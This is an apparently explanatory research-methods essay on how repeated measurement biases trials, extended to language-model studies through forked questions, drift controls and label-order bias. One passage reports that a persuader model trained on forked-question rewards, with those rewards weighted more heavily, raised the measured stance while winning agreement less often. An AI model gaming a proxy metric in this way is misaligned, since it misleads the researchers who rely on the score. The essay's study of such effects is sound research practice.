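Health trials often measure people repeatedly, and French and colleagues made fourteen recommendations for keeping this from biasing the results. Their project, MERIT (Measurement Reactions in Trials), combined a survey of experts and a 2018 workshop with several reviews of the evidence, including Miles and colleagues' review of the question-behaviour effect. The recommendations are expert judgements, not findings from experiments that compared trial designs.

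The guidance describes six ways in which measurement can bias a comparison between groups. The most obvious is measuring the groups differently. For instance, if only the treated patients log their behaviour in an app, logging may remind them of the treatment. But equal measurement can also cause bias. If a walking programme includes a pedometer, and researchers give everyone a pedometer to measure the result, the control group receives part of the programme. A measurement can also work in the same way as the treatment without being part of it. For example, weighing themselves for the researchers may affect people in the same way as keeping a weight diary for the programme. If questions about diet lead everyone to eat more fruit, the programme has less room to increase it. Regular blood tests may cause doctors to give one group more attention, and a demanding schedule may make more people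 drop out of one group than the other.

French and colleagues recommend measuring all groups identically, in the same settings and at the same times, but add that measuring as little as possible usually causes the fewest problems. Where they can, researchers should take outcomes from data that already exist, such as routine health records. To test how a treatment works, for example by changing people's intentions, they can question only some of the participants. If the theory behind the treatment is right, the treatment should affect intentions more than it affects the main outcome, so fewer people are needed to detect the effect on intentions.

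The guidance also covers how expecting to be measured may change behavior. Someone who skips the first weigh-in but knows that another is coming may still lose weight for it, so skipping the baseline measurement doesn't fully protect a control group from the effects of measurement. Participants may also have their own aims. A patient might exaggerate symptoms to get a service, or exaggerate an improvement to help make the treatment more widely available. French and colleagues are especially concerned about trials in which people spend more time with the researchers than on the treatment, which can easily happen when the treatment is a short conversation.

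When a trial raises such concerns, researchers can include a smaller randomised study of its measurements. The result may be imprecise, but they can combine it with results from other studies in a meta-analysis.

### How to ask a forked question

With a language model, a researcher can measure the stance at every turn and still have a conversation that contains no questions. The procedure for a forked question is:

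1. Pause the conversation at a fixed point in the turn and save everything the model would read next, including the developer's instructions at the start (the system prompt).
2. Copy the saved text, and switch off any tools or memory through which the copy could affect something outside itself.
3. Add the question to the copy as a new user message, with a fixed set of possible answers.
4. Record the probability of each answer. If the probabilities are not available, or the model reasons before it answers, draw many answers and count them.
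5. Start a new copy from the same saved text for every other question, wording or order of answers, so that no question follows another.
6. Discard the copies and continue the original conversation.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how seven open models update their views as evidence arrives. One task used posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model received each post in pieces, one per turn. After each piece, the software added a question about whether the poster was in the wrong, recorded the probabilities of the answers A and B, and deleted the question. It did this twice, swapping the meanings of A and B the second time.

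When a simulated poster told the story in conversation, the models were less inclined to blame the poster than when they received the same facts with only the word "Noted" between one fact and the next. This bias was strongest early on, and in larger models it shrank as more evidence arrived, so a single question at the end would have missed much of it. But the conversation alone may not explain the difference, because the system prompt also differed. The model had instructions to talk with the poster like a therapist in the conversation, and to judge the poster in the other condition.

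In another *BayesBench* task with in-context answers, the model had to work out from a user's film ratings which of four types of viewer the user was. After each rating, the software inserted the model's latest guess into the conversation as the model's own reply, so the main results for this task include any carry-over from earlier guesses. The inserted reply also left out the model's uncertainty. If the model gave the four types probabilities of 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent, the conversation would contain only the name of the first.

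#### Forked questions as a training signal

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used forked questions to train a small model to persuade a larger one. The larger model played characters with hidden reasons to resist, such as a doctor who had helped develop the treatment protocol his hospital wanted to replace. After each of the larger model's replies, the software copied its context and, in the copy, asked it three yes-or-no questions, including whether it was more open to the proposal than before. The small model earned a reward when "yes" became more likely. It won full agreement in 52.5 per cent of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8 per cent for the best version trained only on the outcomes of whole conversations.

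Together, the questions took only 0.31 seconds per turn, 14 per cent as long as the visible reply, because the software could reuse its calculations for the text the copies shared. This reuse doesn't let the questions affect the conversation, since in models of this kind the calculations for earlier text do not depend on later text.

The two studies differed in when the question came within a turn. In the Reddit conversations, it came after the user's message and before the model's reply. Liu and colleagues asked after the reply, so the answer could also reflect what the model had just said. A model that concedes a point in its reply might therefore seem more persuaded if it is questioned after the reply than before it.

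Training on the answers also creates a new way for measurement to affect what it measures. The questions never appear in the conversation, but they shape the persuader in the next one. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight of these rewards, the best persuader moved the measured stance just as far but won full agreement in only 30 per cent of scenarios. When a persuader has been trained to raise the measured stance, a high score is weaker evidence that the persuasion worked.

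### What each method removes

A forked question is one of several ways to limit the influence of earlier questions. The table shows what can still affect the model's answer under each method.

| Method | Earlier conversation | Earlier questions | Earlier answers to them | Wording of the current question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | removed | removed | removed | remains |
| Forked question | remains | removed | removed | remains |
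| In-context question, earlier answers hidden | remains | remain | removed | remains |
| In-context question | remains | remain | remain | remains |

A fresh conversation suits a researcher who wants to know the model's initial stance. It is a poor substitute for a fork when the earlier conversation matters, even if the new prompt repeats all the evidence, because the format in which a model receives evidence can change its answers. In a *BayesBench* task, Qwen2.5-3B read the results of 100 coin flips and predicted the next one. Its probability of heads differed from the correct value by an average of 0.26 when it received one result per turn, 0.15 with ten results per turn and 0.18 with all the results in one message. Samanta and colleagues found smaller gaps between formats in larger models.

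Forking removes the researcher's questions but not the opinions a model volunteers. In one of the Reddit conversations, a small Llama model told a poster who had apologised that they had done nothing wrong, although the evidence suggested otherwise. Nobody had asked for a verdict, but the reply stayed in the context and could influence later replies. If the model would make such remarks in ordinary use, the researcher should leave them in.

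Hiding a model's earlier answers helps show whether a change comes from those answers or from having been asked before, though the placeholder that replaces them may also affect the model.

None of the methods stops the current question from affecting its own answer. Shkolnikov raised this objection to the forks that Luo and colleagues used. A fork therefore measures how the model would answer if someone asked at that point.

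#### Comparing answers with actions

Researchers can check whether an answer matches what the model does when nobody has asked for its view. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation about the same patient, choose an action. The researchers kept the conversations separate because studies with people have found that stating a belief can affect later actions.

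If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient's condition, its actions should contain no further information about who is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent probability of being ill but orders treatment for only half of them. If the treated half turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model was using information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies, though relatively small ones in the strongest models. Asking a model to choose an action can also affect it, just as asking about its beliefs can, which limits the test.

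### Why drift needs its own control

A model's stance can change a great deal during a conversation even when nobody asks about it. Geng and colleagues asked models for their views, gave them a task and then asked again. After debates with another model about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers on political issues after reading long political texts. GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent of its answers after reading such texts, but only 1.7 per cent after researching similar material on the web.

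A researcher who asks about a carbon tax throughout a long conversation and sees the answer move can't attribute the movement to the questions without a control conversation that omits the repeated questions but has the same material and length. The length has to match because answers don't drift at a steady rate. When one model tried to persuade another, the other's stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while its choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on. Longer reading generally led to larger shifts when the texts were conservative, but shifts from progressive texts usually came early or not at all.

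Removing the relevant passages doesn't reliably prevent drift either. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each political question, but this did not consistently reduce the shift in the two models they tested. Some apparent drift may also be random variation between samples. A researcher can estimate how much by asking the same question in two fresh conversations, with no task in between.

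### A worked example with three versions of a conversation

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether interim questions make a model harder to persuade. A fixed script argues for a policy over six turns. Before it starts, the model's support averages 48 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researcher runs the conversation many times in three versions and measures support at the end of each run with the same forked question. The figures are invented.

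| Version | What happens after each of the first five turns | Average support after turn six |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | Nothing | 62 |
| Forked questions | The researcher asks in a copy and discards it | 62 |
| In-context questions | The question and answer stay in the conversation | 55 |

Drift is 62 − 48 = 14 points, and reactivity is 55 − 62 = −7 points. Someone who ran only the version with in-context questions would see support rise by 7 points, half the script's effect on an unquestioned model.

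The model reads the same text in the first two versions, so their averages should differ only by chance. A larger difference would mean something from the copies is getting back into the conversation, perhaps through a memory feature or a programming error. The forked version also shows how support changes from turn to turn.

The script has to be fixed because a live persuader could react to the answers. If the model rates its support at 50, a second model may choose a better argument, and the difference of −7 would combine the effect of answering with the effect of the new argument. A live persuader is appropriate when the researcher is studying a setting where persuaders see such answers.

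More versions could help explain the difference. If support also falls to 55 when the five questions are about an unrelated subject, the interruption may be responsible. If support stays at 55 when the model can't see its earlier answers, those answers are probably not the cause.

#### Uncertainty over topics and samples

The result could depend on which policies the researcher chose and on chance in the sampling of replies. Suppose the study covers 40 policies, with 20 conversations per policy in each version. For each policy, the researcher subtracts the average support without questions from the average with in-context questions. The mean of these 40 differences is −7, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √40. The two sources of uncertainty combine as follows:

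SE = √[(b² + 2w²/m) / J]

J is the number of policies and m is the number of conversations per policy in each version. The standard deviation of the true reactivity between policies is b, and that of support between conversations about the same policy is w. With b = 8 and w = 10:

| Policies | Conversations per policy in each version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 1.36 |
| 40 | 200 | 1.27 |
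| 160 | 5 | 0.81 |

With 40 policies and 20 conversations about each, the 95 per cent confidence interval is −9.8 to −4.2. Ten times as many conversations about the same policies would hardly narrow it. Spreading the original 800 conversations over 160 policies, five for each, would cut the standard error by two-fifths.

If the researcher treated the 800 conversations in each version as the only source of random variation, the standard error would be 0.5. That figure applies only to these 40 policies, so it doesn't measure how well the result generalizes to others. Closely related policies, such as a carbon tax and a petrol tax, also provide less independent information than unrelated ones, so the researcher should group them in the analysis.

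Average reactivity can hide large differences between policies. If reactivity is normally distributed with a mean of −7 and a standard deviation of 8, it is positive for about one policy in five. If questions make the model hold to its starting position, they will lower support when the script argues for a policy and raise it when the script argues against one. These effects could cancel out in an average, so the researcher should measure movement in the direction of the argument.

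### Labels, wordings and near-certain answers

Models may favour an answer because of its letter or its place in a list. For a question with K possible answers, Samanta and colleagues asked K times, moving every answer along by one letter each time, and averaged each answer's probabilities. A five-point rating question therefore has to be asked five times, instead of the 120 times needed to cover every possible order. Samanta and colleagues prove that averaging in this way removes the bias completely if each letter adds or subtracts a fixed amount of probability.

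The correction is only approximate if the letter shifts the log-odds instead. Suppose a model would give "yes" a probability of 0.90 without any bias, and labeling an answer A adds 1 to its log-odds. The probability of "yes" is then 0.96 when "yes" is A and 0.77 when it is B, which average to 0.86. Averaging the log-odds would recover 0.90 here. Researchers can calculate both averages and check whether their conclusion depends on which one they use.

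When a researcher asks repeated questions in one conversation, a model that has answered "A" five times may repeat the letter rather than the opinion. The researcher can tell the two apart by changing which answer each letter stands for between questions. If the conversation covers several topics, the researcher should also randomise their order.

#### Checking the answer probabilities

In the persuasion study, 83.3 per cent of the answers were nearly certain, meaning that "yes" or "no" had a probability of about 97.5 per cent or more. Log-odds would show small changes in such answers, but Liu and colleagues avoided them because they are unbounded and would have made the rewards unstable. Their software also received probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. If either word was missing from those 20, the software assigned it a probability of about 0.0000003, so extreme log-odds would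 partly have reflected this arbitrary figure.

A pilot study can show how many answers are nearly certain, and the researcher can then add questions on which the model is less sure. Answers to these questions need the most careful measurement. When Liu and colleagues recalculated 309 measurements using all possible tokens, the undecided ones changed by an average of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.005 for the others.

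A model may also be very unlikely to give any of the permitted answers. In *BayesBench*, if A and B together had a probability below 1 per cent, the software recorded an even split and flagged the case. Averaging many such cases would make a model that rarely answers in the required format look undecided. It is safer to count them as missing and report how many there were.

#### Using several wordings

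*Believed but Not Said* (2026) studied group discussions between models and asked each model a question privately, keeping the answer out of the group chat. The prompt told the model to base its answer on its knowledge and the group's discussion, so a false answer could be a report of the discussion rather than the model's own view. The researchers asked again, this time for the answer the model itself believed. Of the false answers, 86.4 per cent stayed false and 9.1 per cent became true. The original wording therefore did not cause most of the false answers, but it may account for about one in eleven.

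Because the private answers had never entered the chat, the researchers could run this test by rebuilding each model's context from saved logs and changing only the instruction. They did not have to rerun any discussions. If the questions had been asked in the chat, a new wording would have required new conversations, since it could have affected everything after it.

If a wording raises support equally in every version of a conversation, the increase cancels out in the subtraction and does not affect the estimate of reactivity. In the worked example, the researcher would mainly want to know whether the difference of −7 holds under each wording.

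### Memory outside the conversation

Some chat products keep notes about users, and these notes can carry a question from one session into the next, even after the researcher has deleted the fork. Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, can also write to files or send messages. If a fork can write to the same files as the original, the original may later read what the fork wrote.

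The researcher should switch off persistent memory or restore it to its saved state before each run. With a commercial product, this may require a new account for every conversation. To check that nothing carries over, the researcher can mention an unusual invented fact in one conversation and ask about it in another. A correct answer would show that information carried over, though a failure to recall the fact does not prove that nothing did.

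If people normally use a model with memory on, a study of that use should leave it on. The study should space repeated questions as far apart as real users would, and its comparison group needs the same number of sessions without the questions.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to tell what could have influenced each answer. For a language model, a report should include:

- the model's exact version, its settings, the system prompt and every wording of the question;
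- the point in the turn at which each question came, and whether the question, the answer or any reasoning stayed in the context;
- the state of memory and tools, and the result of any test for leaks;
- the number of topics, wordings and conversations, and how the analysis accounts for each;
- the average stance in every version, including the starting stance, as well as the differences between versions;
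- the share of answers that were nearly certain, and the share that did not fit the permitted options.

For a study with people, researchers should report how many times each group had previously answered the question, how long the gaps were, whether participants expected further questions and how many dropped out of each group. They should also report whether they chose the main comparison before they saw the data. This is especially important when a study has several versions, wordings and measures, because there are many chances to find a difference somewhere.
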